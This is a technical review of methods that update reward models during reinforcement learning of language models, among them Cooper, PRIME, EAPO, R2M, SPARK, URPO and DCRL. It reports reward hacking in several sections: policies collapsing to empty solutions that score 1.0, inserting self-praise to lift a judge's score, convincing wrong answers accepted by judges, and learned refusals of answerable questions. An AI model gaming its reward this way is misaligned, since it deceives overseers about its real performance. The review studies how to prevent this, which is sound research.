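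Routing sends uncertain comparisons to a judge, but the judge makes mistakes too. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 78.9% of the hardest RM-Bench comparisons, and a wrong verdict changes the advantage as much as a right one. As the policy drifts, more pairs may also exceed the threshold and need judging. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold to the judge's capacity. Late in training, the reward model would then have to decide comparisons that would have gone to the judge earlier, unless the trainer also retrains it on the judge's verdicts.

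None of these studies trained a policy specifically on reasoning tasks, so a trainer who wants to use an error estimate there has to test it first. The trainer can reuse the labelled sample of the policy's own answers that was used to test the reward model's accuracy. For each question, the trainer checks whether the pairs of answers that the reward model ranks wrongly have larger estimated errors than the pairs it ranks correctly. Comparing the results of sending the judge pairs chosen by the estimate with those of sending it the same number of random pairs shows whether the estimate adds anything to the judge's own accuracy. Reading the answers with the highest scores and the smallest estimated errors can also reveal mistakes that the estimate missed.

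## Retraining the reward model against outside evidence

An error estimate can flag a doubtful score, but correcting the reward model requires new labels on the current policy's answers. In co-training, the trainer collects these labels throughout the run.

The safest labels come from evidence that the policy does not control, such as a reference answer, a test suite or an engine of codified rules. If the reward model's own scores served as labels, an update would confirm its mistakes, and an empty solution that scored 1.0 would become a training example of a perfect one. (Some methods do take their labels from the policy's own votes or judgments, which makes this problem much harder to avoid.)

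If a checker can label every answer, it could also supply the reward directly. Co-training is therefore worthwhile only if the reward model adds something the checker lacks, such as tolerance of unusual formats or the ability to judge each step.

### One round of co-training

Hong and colleagues' method, Cooper, updates VerifyRM, the reward model that, when frozen, made the policy worse. Each training step has two stages.

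1. The policy writes 16 answers to a question. VerifyRM scores each answer between 0 and 1, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. Math-Verify, the rule-based checker, looks for correct answers among the 16, and the training code picks one of them at random. An assistant language model rewrites it into a wrong solution of similar length. If Math-Verify doesn't reject the rewritten copy, the assistant tries again. VerifyRM then trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss.

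If the code cannot build a valid pair for a question, VerifyRM skips it.

Math-Verify seldom accepts a wrong answer but rejects many correct ones, so Cooper uses it to find correct examples and uses VerifyRM for scoring.

Math-Verify's rejections are weaker evidence, since 204 of the 738 answers it rejected on VerifyBench were correct. The share should be lower among copies that the assistant was told to corrupt, but the assistant in these experiments had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and may sometimes have failed to introduce an error. A correct copy in a format that Math-Verify can't read would then enter training as a bad example.

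### Cooper against a frozen model and a fixed checker

Hong and colleagues trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, on 10,000 problems from DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics questions. They then averaged each policy's accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school to competition level.

| Reward | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.57 | 38.50 |
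| Frozen VerifyRM | 29.17 | 24.80 |
| Math-Verify | 57.48 | 42.19 |
| Cooper | 58.02 | 42.69 |

Two of the Qwen figures differ from the published averages. The paper reports an average of 38.91 for the frozen reward model, but the five scores it lists average 29.17. It reports 54.93 for the policy before training, but the listed scores average 54.57. The text describes the fall as 16%, which is the difference in percentage points between the two published averages. On the listed scores, the policy lost 25 points, nearly half of its starting accuracy.

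The collapse began near step 120. The reward from the frozen model jumped to almost 1, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 58% to below 52%. Under Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

Cooper is clearly better than training to the end against a frozen VerifyRM. But the policy trained against the frozen model had already reached about 58% on MATH500 before the collapse, and Cooper finished at 58.05%. Stopping the frozen run before the collapse might have worked about as well on that benchmark, but Hong and colleagues did not include an early-stopped run in their comparison.

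Cooper's lead over the fixed checker is only 0.54 points for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama. Each policy scored higher with Cooper on four of the five benchmarks, so the direction is fairly consistent. Sampling eight answers per problem reduces noise in the evaluation, but it does not show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training. A half-point difference could easily fall within that variation.

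The lead does not depend much on Cooper's finer-grained scores, since the Qwen average was still 57.86 when the researchers rounded every score to 0 or 1. VerifyRM probably helps by accepting correct answers that Math-Verify cannot parse. The fixed two-stage checker that Huang and colleagues tested also does this, without any updates, and it gained 2.3 points over rules alone. The main benefit of updating VerifyRM seems to be that it stays safe to use for longer.

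### Step rewards from outcome labels

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, derive step rewards from a checker's verdicts on complete answers. Their method, PRIME, uses a second language model as the reward model:

reward for a token = β · log(π_φ / π_ref)

where π_φ is the probability that the reward model gives to the token, and π_ref is the probability under the reference model, here the starting policy. The sum over all tokens is the score of the whole answer. The sigmoid function turns that sum into an estimated probability that the answer is correct, and the reward model trains on the checker's verdict with cross-entropy loss.

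Suppose β is 0.05 and every token in a 400-token answer is 10% more probable under the reward model than under the reference. Each token then has a reward of about 0.005, and the answer's score is 1.91, which corresponds to an 87% chance of being correct. A token that is only a tenth as probable under the reward model as under the reference has a reward of −0.115, which cancels the rewards of about 24 of the other tokens.

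Each label covers a complete answer, but the reward model trains on many answers. If a mistaken step appears mostly in wrong answers, training makes it less probable under the reward model, and its tokens get negative rewards. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced the idea, found that adding step labels brought no further improvement.

In each PRIME step, the policy writes four answers to each of 256 questions. The checker marks them, and the code drops questions that are too easy or too hard. The reward model scores every token and then trains on the same answers and verdicts, so it needs no additional labels. The policy update combines the token rewards with the checker's verdicts.

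After 240 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy averaged 41.0 on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. The paper reports an average of 36.9 for the same policy trained with the checker alone, but the seven scores it lists average 38.1, which reduces the advantage from 4.1 points to 2.9. With three other optimisers, the advantage ranged from 1.7 to 3.6 points.

PRIME both adds token rewards and updates them, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. To test updating alone, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on an extra 500,000 examples generated by Llama and Qwen models, then froze it in one run and updated it in another. They tracked how often each version scored the policy's correct answers above its wrong ones. The frozen model started out accurate but became steadily less so, while the updated one improved. The policy also did better with the updated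 model.

A third reward model did best. It began as a copy of the starting policy, with no reward training, so it initially gave every token a reward of zero. Cui and colleagues suggest that starting the reward model from the same weights as the policy, and training it only on the policy's answers, reduced the distribution shift.

### Rewarding the evidence behind an answer

In questions about long documents, a policy can guess the right answer or cite the wrong passage. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*, require the policy to quote its evidence before it reasons. Their method, EAPO, uses this reward:

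0.1 · format + 0.3 · evidence + 0.6 · answer

A language model compares the answer with the reference. A separate generative reward model rates the quoted evidence from 1 to 5. The code then rescales the ratings within each group of answers to a range of 0 to 1.

Every 20 training steps, the reward model trains on its own recent ratings, but only on those that match the outcome. These are high ratings for evidence that led to a correct answer and low ratings for evidence that led to a wrong one.

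Across eight benchmarks, Qwen3-30B-Thinking averaged 58.0 before training, 59.2 after training without the evidence reward and 63.1 with EAPO. For two other policies, EAPO beat training without the evidence reward by 1.2 and 2.5 points. Three annotators also checked 100 sampled questions that the policies trained with and without the evidence reward had both answered correctly. The quoted evidence was enough to support the answer in 97.3% of cases with EAPO and 92.6% without the evidence reward.

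The evidence for updating the reward model is narrower. On MuSiQue, one of the eight benchmarks, progress stalled after about step 50 with a frozen reward model but continued with the updated one. The updated reward model's accuracy at picking the best evidence from six samples also rose from 69% to 74% over 60 steps.

EAPO's filter has a weakness that Cooper's pairs avoid. The correct answer is outside evidence about the outcome, but only indirect evidence about the quality of the quoted passage. If the reward model gives a good passage a low rating and the policy answers correctly, the filter discards the example, so the reward model gets no direct correction. If the policy quotes an irrelevant passage, guesses correctly and receives a high rating, the filter keeps the example and reinforces the error.

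### When the evidence can pay the reward directly

Some fields have codified rules that a program can use to check individual steps. Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *CoEvo*, built rule engines, which they call oracles, for diagnosing faults in ventilation equipment, diagnosing diseases and analysing legal cases. The oracle gives each step +1 for a pass, −1 for a violation or 0 if it abstains. Two further rewards depend on the oracle. One is for reaching the certified conclusion with enough support, and the other is for steps on which the policy's own solutions disagree. The disagreement determines which steps get a closer check, but only the oracle's verdict can raise or lower the reward.

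CoEvo uses one language model to write new problems and solve them, without training a reward model. The oracle confirms that each problem has a definite answer. The problems become harder as the policy improves, but the rules for judging solutions never change.

This makes CoEvo a useful comparison for co-training. The table gives the share of ventilation cases in which the policy reached the right conclusion through valid reasoning.

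| Version | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|
| Full CoEvo | 92.7% |
| Learned process reward model instead of the oracle | 88.3% |
| Existing problems only | 84.9% |
| No separate rewards for steps | 83.9% |
| Voting among the policy's solutions instead of the oracle | 78.8% |

Replacing the oracle with a learned model lowered the score by 4.4 points, so there is little reason to learn a reward that a program can compute reliably. Training only on existing problems lowered the score by 7.8 points. With a good fixed checker, adapting the questions may help more than adapting the reward.

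The oracle can be incomplete. With 90%, 75% and 50% of the rules available in training, the policy reached 91.8%, 89.9% and 85.6%, respectively. Missing rules lead to abstentions, which give no reward and so do not reward errors.

Each of the three rule sets took 28 to 62 hours of expert work. Each came from the same knowledge as its benchmark, so a high score partly measures agreement with that source. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the medical cases with an oracle built from an independent medical database, the result changed by only 1.1 points.

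### How an update can damage the reward model

Outside evidence doesn't guarantee that an update will help. *RL Tango* (2025) describes a generative reward model that judges each step and then the whole solution. It earns a reward when its final verdict matches the checker's. Early in training, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the reward model quickly collapsed to calling every solution incorrect. If the policy solves 10% of its questions, that verdict is right 90% of the time but gives the policy no useful information.

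The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to the less common type of solution, with weights inversely proportional to the square root of each type's frequency. With 10 correct and 90 wrong solutions, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one, so the wrong ones outweigh the correct ones by three to one instead of nine to one. PRIME reduces the same imbalance by dropping questions that are too easy or too hard. Cooper avoids it by pairing each correct answer with one wrong version of it.

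A second danger is that the reward model can learn the checker's errors. If the policy gets only 10% of its answers right, Math-Verify's precision would be about 72%, so more than a quarter of the answers Cooper uses as positive examples would be wrong. If those wrong answers share a feature that the policy can copy, retraining would teach the reward model to reward that feature.

Updates can also stop when they are most needed. Cooper needs at least one accepted answer to each question to update VerifyRM. If the policy has switched to empty solutions, as in the AIME runs, there may be no accepted answers left, and VerifyRM would not be updated, so the updates have to begin while the policy still solves some problems.

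VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed near 89.7% throughout Cooper's training, which suggests that the updates did not damage its general ability. However, the benchmark's answers came from models other than the policy. A trainer should therefore also periodically label a fresh sample of the policy's own answers, and return to the previous reward model if an update lowers accuracy on either set.

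### Choices and costs

| Method | Outside evidence | Bad examples | Reward model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | Math-Verify and a reference answer | Corrupted copies of correct answers | Every step |
| PRIME | Reference answers or unit tests | The policy's wrong answers | Every step |
| RL Tango | Reference answers | The policy's wrong answers | In blocks, alternating with the policy |
| EAPO | Reference answers | Low-rated evidence that led to wrong answers | Every 20 steps |

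The best update rate is unclear, because none of these comparisons varied it systematically. Updating too rarely gives the policy time to exploit a flaw, but a noisy batch may change the reward if updates are too frequent. PRIME trains its reward model at twice the policy's learning rate. In one test, Cui and colleagues updated the reward model before scoring each batch instead of afterwards. This raised its accuracy but hardly changed the policy's training results, so a one-step delay seems harmless. EAPO's interval of 20 steps looks reasonable because the frozen VerifyRM took about 120 steps to fail, although a larger learning rate or a weaker reward model could shorten the safe period.

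The source of bad examples affects which flaws an update can correct. PRIME trains directly on the policy's wrong answers, including any that exploit the reward model. Cooper instead uses an assistant to make a corrupted copy of a correct answer. Suppose VerifyRM overrates solutions that end with a confident self-check, and the policy starts adding one to every answer. If the corrupted copy keeps the self-check, both examples contain it, and the update does not directly train VerifyRM to stop rewarding it. If the assistant leaves it out, the self-check appears only in the correct example and may earn a higher reward after the update.

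Corrupted copies are still useful because they are available even when all the policy's answers are correct, and they closely match the good example in subject and length. A trainer could use both kinds and prioritize the policy's highest-scoring wrong answers. A model or a person should first review the checker's rejections, since many of the high-scoring answers it rejects may be correct.

Another choice is whether to replay old data. *DeepSeekMath* mixes 10% of older examples into each update. Cooper and PRIME train the reward model only on the current batch, and EAPO uses the most recent answers. Replay should make it less likely that an old flaw in the reward model returns and the policy exploits it again, but none of the three papers tests this.

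Giving the learned reward too much weight can also lower accuracy. At EAPO's usual weights, a correct answer with the worst evidence earns 0.7, more than the 0.4 for a wrong answer with the best evidence. When Guan and colleagues raised the evidence weight to 0.5 and lowered the answer weight to 0.4, the wrong answer could earn 0.6, more than the 0.5 for the correct one. Average accuracy fell from 63.1 to 59.2, the same as with no evidence reward. *rePIRL* (2026), which also alternates between updating the policy and updating a process reward model, gives the learned reward only 5% or 10% of the weight of the outcome reward.

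The compute needed for retraining depends mostly on the reward model's size and how many answers it trains on. For each question, Cooper generates at least one corrupted copy on top of the policy's 16 answers, which is about 6% more text. VerifyRM trains on only two answers per question, but it is as large as the Qwen policy and needs its own memory for training. PRIME trains a reward model of the policy's size on every answer the policy trains on. PRIME reached the checker-only run's training reward in 40% of the steps, so it saves compute as long as each step uses less than 2.5 times as much.

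In EAPO, training the reward model took about 2 GPU-hours, compared with 72 for training a 30-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. Updating a reward model occasionally can therefore take little compute.

### Adaptation or extra labels

An updated reward model is trained on more labelled answers than a frozen one, so its advantage may come from the additional data. VerifyRM's original training set had 58,700 answers. Cooper could add up to 100,000 pairs, or 200,000 answers, over ten passes through 10,000 questions. The comparison with the frozen VerifyRM cannot separate the effect of these extra labels from that of updating during training.

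PRIME provides better evidence that the amount of training data is not the whole explanation. By step 240, the reward model that started as a copy of the policy had trained on at most 246,000 answers, about half the number of extra examples used to train the frozen model, yet it gave better results.

But those answers also came from the policy itself, while the frozen model had learned from the answers of other models. A frozen reward model trained on a large sample from the starting policy might recover part of the gain. To separate the effect of timing from that of the data, researchers would have to train a frozen model on the same labels as the updated one, and the published comparisons for Cooper, PRIME and EAPO do not include such a run. This matters in practice because developers can collect labels once and reuse them, whereas co-training adds work and new ways to fail to every run.

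## Updating the reward from the policy's own signals

Outside labels take work to collect, and many tasks have no checker to supply them. Some methods therefore update the reward using the policy's internal states, its weights or its judgments of its own answers. Such an update can correct a wrong score only if it adds information that the old score lacked. In most of these methods, that information still comes from known answers or human preferences.

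### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

An ordinary reward model reads only text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (ICML 2026) presents R2M, which also uses the policy's hidden states, the vectors a language model computes internally for each token. Each training step has four parts.

1. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, and the code saves the hidden states from its last layer.
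2. The reward model's language model condenses the question and answer into one vector. A small attention layer uses this vector to extract relevant information from the hidden states. The scoring head then turns a weighted mix of the original vector and the extracted information into a score.
3. RLOO or GRPO updates the policy.
4. The code refreshes the hidden states and selects the answers with the highest and lowest scores in each group. The attention layer and scoring head then train on this pair, while the rest of the reward model stays frozen.

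At first the score depends only on the original vector. The weight of the hidden-state information rises during training, to a maximum of 30% or 40% depending on the policy. The training loss is

loss = 0.7 · L_BT + 0.3 · L_GRE

L_BT = −log σ(r_top − r_bottom)

L_GRE = −Σ p_j · log p_j

L_BT is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with the reward model's own ranking in place of the human label. For L_GRE, the code standardises the scores within the group and applies a softmax to get shares p_j that sum to 1. The loss is the entropy of these shares, which is low when one answer scores well above the others. For example, it is 1.06 for scores of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.79 for 1, 0, 0, 0.

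The researchers added this second term to counter saturation, since reward models often give similar scores to a policy's later answers. Because the code standardises the scores first, doubling every gap leaves L_GRE unchanged. The term therefore encourages one answer to score clearly above the rest more than it encourages wider gaps in general. The researchers argue that random noise between equally good answers cancels out on average, but a consistent bias towards one kind of answer would not.

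The table shows win rates with RLOO. AlpacaEval 2 tests chat, and TL;DR tests summaries of Reddit posts.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 26.0 | 30.2 | 75.3 |
| Extra training on labelled preferences | 27.4 | 32.2 | 67.3 |
| Head retrained on its own ranking, without hidden states | 27.0 | 31.8 | 66.9 |
| Hidden states added, without training | 20.5 | 27.4 | 50.6 |
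| R2M | 31.2 | 38.2 | 81.6 |

R2M raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 5.2 and 8.0 points and the TL;DR win rate by 6.3 points. Training with R2M produced shorter chat answers than training with the frozen reward model, so length does not explain the gain. The experiments did not cover reasoning tasks.

Retraining the head on its own ranking helped slightly in chat but lowered the TL;DR win rate by 8.4 points. Extra training on labelled preferences lowered it by almost as much, so the drop is not clear evidence against self-labelling. The hidden states clearly matter, because the Llama policy's win rate was only 26.4% when the researchers replaced them with random noise.

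The reward model also became more accurate without new labels. On 1,024 labelled pairs of chat answers, its accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy. This is probably because the reward model ranks the best and worst answers in a group correctly more often than it ranks close pairs. It can learn from those easy comparisons which hidden states go with good answers, then use those states to rank harder pairs. However, the test pairs came from a fixed dataset, so the result does not show whether R2M would catch a new exploit in the policy's own answers.

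### How a ranking can confirm itself

Suppose a reward model gives a wrong answer the highest score in its group, 1.0, and a correct answer the lowest, 0.4. Training on the model's own ranking treats the wrong answer as the winner. For simplicity, assume that each score moves independently and that the learning rate is 1. The Bradley-Terry loss then raises the wrong answer's score and lowers the correct answer's score, each by the probability that the model currently assigns to the correct answer being better.

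| | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Estimated chance that the wrong answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.40 | 65% |
| One update on its own ranking | 1.35 | 0.05 | 79% |
| Two updates on its own ranking | 1.57 | −0.17 | 85% |
| One update on an outside label instead | 0.35 | 1.05 | 33% |

After one update on its own ranking, the margin has grown from 0.60 to 1.31. With these two answers, RLOO would push the policy towards the wrong one more than twice as hard. GRPO would give advantages of +1 and −1 before and after the update, so the policy would still learn the wrong answer, but the wider margin would not make it learn faster. One update on an outside label reverses the ranking.

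A real reward model scores all answers with the same weights, so training on correct rankings for other questions can sometimes fix a mistake like this. This is more likely if the mistakes are rare and unrelated. If the reward model overrates every answer that contains an apology, many of the labels it generates will reinforce that error.

### One model as solver and judge

A second approach trains one model both to solve problems and to judge answers. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) uses only questions with known answers. A rule-based checker scores each attempt, and GRPO updates the model using those scores. SPARK then reuses the same attempts to train the model to decide whether an answer is correct, choose the better of two answers, and correct a wrong answer, with labels taken from the checker's verdicts.

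SPARK therefore does not mix checkable problems with self-judged ones during training. It uses the model's judgment of its own answer only at test time, when the model tries again if it finds a mistake.

The table gives average scores for two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, one of which also reads images.

| Training | Text model: mathematics | Text model: judging | Image model: mathematics | Image model: judging |
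|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| Solving only | 51.8 | 44.4 | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| Judging only | 51.6 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Solving and judging | 53.2 | 46.0 | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| SPARK | 56.6 | 57.3 | 58.8 | 54.1 |

Training on both skills beat training on either one alone. The full method, SPARK, did better still, but some of its lead in mathematics probably comes from the extra attempts it makes at test time. When the researchers allowed the image model trained only to solve problems the same extra attempts, its score rose from 55.2 to 56.6, about two points below SPARK's. The untrained model's score fell from 49.1 to 39.9 under the same procedure because it often misjudged its answers. For the text model, about two-thirds of SPARK's lead over solving-only training comes from seven problems on two small competition tests.

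Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, do include self-judged prompts. Their model trains on three kinds of data.

- For mathematics and code with known answers, rules supply the reward.
- For preference data, the model scores several existing answers, and its reward measures how well its ranking matches the labelled one.
- For open-ended instructions, the model writes eight answers, reads them together and scores each one. These scores become the rewards.

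The reward for preference data is Kendall's τ, the number of correctly ordered pairs minus wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the labelled order is A, B, C and the model scores them 8, 5 and 6. It orders two of the three pairs correctly, so its reward is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Only labelled preferences directly train the model's judging. The self-judged prompts enter training after a 100-step warm-up on the other two kinds of data.

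The researchers compared URPO with training against a separate generative reward model.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval: separate judge | AlpacaEval: URPO | Mathematics: separate judge | Mathematics: URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 42.2 | 44.8 | 32.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning | 39.4 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 36.8 | 39.3 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra reasoning data | 36.2 | 41.5 | 26.4 | 27.4 |

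URPO consistently improved instruction following, but it had a clear advantage in mathematics with only one of the four starting models. Training that model without self-judged prompts gave a mathematics average of 35.0, so those prompts added little to reasoning. Leaving them out had a much larger effect on AlpacaEval, where the score fell from 44.8 to 31.4. That run had no open-ended prompts at all, so it does not isolate the value of self-judging.

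The evidence for URPO as a judge is its RewardBench score of 85.2, compared with 83.6 for the separate reward model. That score comes from the run without self-judged prompts, so it shows that adding reasoning problems to preference data can improve a judge, but not that the judge improves by scoring its own answers.

### Copying the policy's weights into the judge

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DCRL*, start the policy and the judge from the same weights. At the end of each pass through the training data, they replace the judge's weights with the policy's. The judge also receives a prompt with three layers of criteria:

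- "Axioms" stay fixed throughout. One puts correctness above style, and another forbids using length to decide the score.
- "Theorems" apply to one subject area, such as mathematics, and change only when the subject does.
- "Corollaries" are practical scoring tips that the judge rewrites during training.

To guide the rewriting, the code gives the judge recent scoring examples, the average advantage and the policy's training accuracy. Training accuracy is outside evidence because it depends on known answers or program tests. The sample prompt also describes execution-based checks as the main signal and the judge's score as an additional reward, but the published algorithm includes only the judge's score.

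The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with three kinds of reward. The figures below are the percentages of problems solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Reward | Competition mathematics (OlympiadBench) | Competition code (CodeContests) | General reasoning (BBEH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9 | 26.2 | 31.1 |
| Frozen judge without a rubric | 14.3 | 32.6 | 32.3 |
| DCRL | 21.1 | 36.8 | 35.1 |

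The combined method did best on all three, but the frozen judge had neither the layered criteria nor the weight updates, so a good fixed rubric might explain much of the gain. Separating the effects would take two runs, one that changes only the criteria and one that changes only the weights.

The researchers also prove that, under their assumptions, the difference between the policy's and the judge's reasoning stays within a fixed bound. This follows largely from copying the weights, since only the prompts can then make the two differ. A judge that shares all the policy's mistakes would still satisfy the bound, because it only limits how much the two disagree.

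### Do solving and judging improve together?

The main argument for these methods is that a model that solves problems better should also judge answers better. Using a single model also saves the memory and computation that a separate reward model would need. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues tested the link between solving and judging by measuring both in ten model settings. The table shows six of them. The mathematics solving score is the average of AIME 2024 and 2025, and the judging scores measure how often the model correctly judged whether an answer was right.

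| Model | Solving mathematics | Judging mathematics | Solving code | Judging code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 90.3 | 86.9 | 75.8 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 71.1 | 71.0 | 55.1 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.5 | 73.6 | 27.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 24.9 | 69.4 | 25.1 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12.2 | 75.3 | 29.5 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.9 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 65.9 |

Across all ten settings, solving and judging performance correlate at about 0.95 for code and 0.74 for mathematics. GPT-4o is the main exception, as it scores poorly on AIME but judges well. Without it, the mathematics correlation rises to 0.88.

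Larger models with better training data may be better at both solving problems and judging answers, so a correlation between the two abilities across models does not show that training one model to solve problems will make it a better judge. Qwen3-8B gives a closer comparison because the same model can answer with or without extended reasoning. Turning that reasoning on nearly tripled its AIME score but raised its accuracy as a mathematics judge by only 1.6 points. Its accuracy as a code judge rose by 11.8 points.

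The SPARK experiments also had mixed results. Training only on solving problems raised the image model's judging score by 8 points but lowered the text model's by about 1.

### Shared blind spots

A model can judge well on average and still accept its own most persuasive mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 policies on GSM8K using their own verdicts, without reference answers and with most written reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but only 20% were correct.

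Judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the policy's errors. Using stronger judges and instructing them to recalculate the answer did not solve the problem. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so the gap can grow less when the policy already solves most questions.

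Models can also learn unjustified doubts from their judges. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes models that learned to refuse questions they could answer because their judge doubted that type of answer. Consistent errors of this kind spread from judge to model more readily than random ones, and using a panel of judges did not remove doubts that its members shared.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

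| Method | Main safeguard | Evidence from ablations |
|---|---|---|
| R2M | Trains on only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and limits the weight of hidden states | Neither safeguard was removed; dropping either loss term cost 2.0 to 2.5 points |
| SPARK | Uses the checker's verdicts as labels for judging | No comparison with self-made labels |
| URPO | Trains on labelled preferences, with a 100-step warm-up | Without preference data, RewardBench was 62.4; no run omitted only the warm-up |
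| DCRL | Keeps the most general criteria fixed and uses training accuracy to revise others | No separate test of either |

URPO provides the clearest evidence that outside labels matter. Without preference data, its judge scored only slightly higher than the untrained model's 57.2. Lu and colleagues do not report how well that version solved problems or followed instructions, so the weaker judge's effect on the policy is unknown.

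*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that in long runs where a model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 10% of prompts, or even just 1%, prevented the collapse. Known answers for a small part of the training set may therefore be enough to stabilise a run, although the share needed could differ for other models and tasks.

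Rules can also set part of the reward directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses rules this way because policies can learn to raise a judge's score by inserting praise for their own output, which cannot change a rule-based score.

Overall accuracy can hide self-confirmation, because a judge may become more confident on pairs it already ranks correctly while its mistakes get worse. A trainer can check for this by tracking the pairs that the judge ranks wrongly in the labelled sample of the policy's answers. The new signal is useful if later updates correct many of these rankings without reversing correct ones. If the judge's margins on the wrongly ranked pairs keep growing, it needs outside labels before training continues.

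## Reward models that give reasons for their scores

When a reward model ranks a pair of answers wrongly, a trainer needs to know why. The score alone doesn't show this, since a 0.8 could reflect sound mathematics, length or a confident tone. There are two main ways to make a reward easier to explain. A generative reward model can write its reasons before it gives a verdict, or an attribution method can split a finished score among the words of the answer to show which raised or lowered it.

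### Training a model to reason about answers

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to compare two answers. Following its prompt, the model first classifies the question. For mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself and then compares both answers with its solution. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric, explains the weights and judges both answers on each criterion. In both cases, it ends by naming the better answer.

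Training has two stages:

1. The model imitates about 8,700 judgments written by stronger models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts, about a quarter of which reached the wrong verdict. The researchers gave each faulty draft and the correct verdict to OpenAI's o3, which rewrote the reasoning to fit.
2. For each of about 64,000 labelled pairs, the model writes seven judgments. A judgment earns +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 otherwise, and GRPO updates the model.

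The second stage rewards only the verdict, and some examples in the first stage justify a verdict that o3 already had, so neither stage guarantees that the reasons are sound.

Readers can check written reasons and find mistakes that a bare score would hide. When RM-R1 compared two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave accuracy 40% of the weight. One of its written reasons for rejecting a list of 11 symptoms was that the list included an untypical one, vision loss. That reason is weak because the disease can damage the retina.

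*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a simpler training method. The model, RRM, starts from versions of Qwen that already produce long reasoning, so the researchers skip the imitation stage. They train it on about 420,000 pairs of answers, using the same reward of +1 or −1 for the verdict. The labels come from existing preference data, GPT-4o and a rule-based checker.

RRM compares exactly two answers at a time and cannot return a tie. To score a larger group, the researchers have it judge many pairs and convert the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. If only the best of n answers matters, a knockout tournament can find it in n − 1 comparisons.

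DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter reward model, writes principles for each question before it assesses the answers. Liu and colleagues trained it to do this with reinforcement learning. Unlike RRM, it can score a single answer, and a trainer can sample several sets of principles and combine their scores. On pairs of answers to mathematics, science and general academic questions, a vote over 32 samples from DeepSeek-GRM was right 63.6% of the time. Gemma-2-27B, a general model of the same size, reached 61.5%, and a single judgment from the 32-billion-parameter RRM reached 80.7%. RRM began with a model trained for reasoning, so its higher score does not show that writing principles is a worse method.

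All three reward models adapt to the question while their weights stay frozen. RM-R1 also receives both answers before it writes its rubric, so its criteria can depend on the policy's current answers. But the reward model does not learn between training steps, unlike a system that revises its rubrics during the run.

### How much the reasons add

Chen and colleagues compared RM-R1 with scalar reward models on three benchmarks.

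| Reward model | Output | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B | Score | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | Score | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| RM-R1 32B, from a reasoning model | Reasons and verdict | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 |
| RM-R1 7B, from a chat model | Reasons and verdict | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 |

The larger RM-R1 has a clear lead only on RM-Bench, where it scored 91.8 on mathematics and 74.1 on code, compared with 65.6 and 56.8 for INF-ORM. The smaller RM-R1 has no advantage over a scalar model of similar size. Reasoning seems to help most when the reward model can solve the problems well enough itself.

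These reward models differ in training data and starting weights as well as output. For a fairer test, the RRM researchers trained a second model, DirectJudge, from the same starting weights and on the same data, but without written reasoning. The table shows accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench.

| | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge 7B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
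| RRM 7B | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| DirectJudge 32B | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| RRM 32B | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |

Written reasoning added 10.5 and 7.4 points on reasoning tasks. Results on other tasks were mixed, and the larger RRM scored 4 points lower than DirectJudge on hard chat. The comparison may favour RRM, because both models started from weights trained to reason at length, and DirectJudge could not use that skill.

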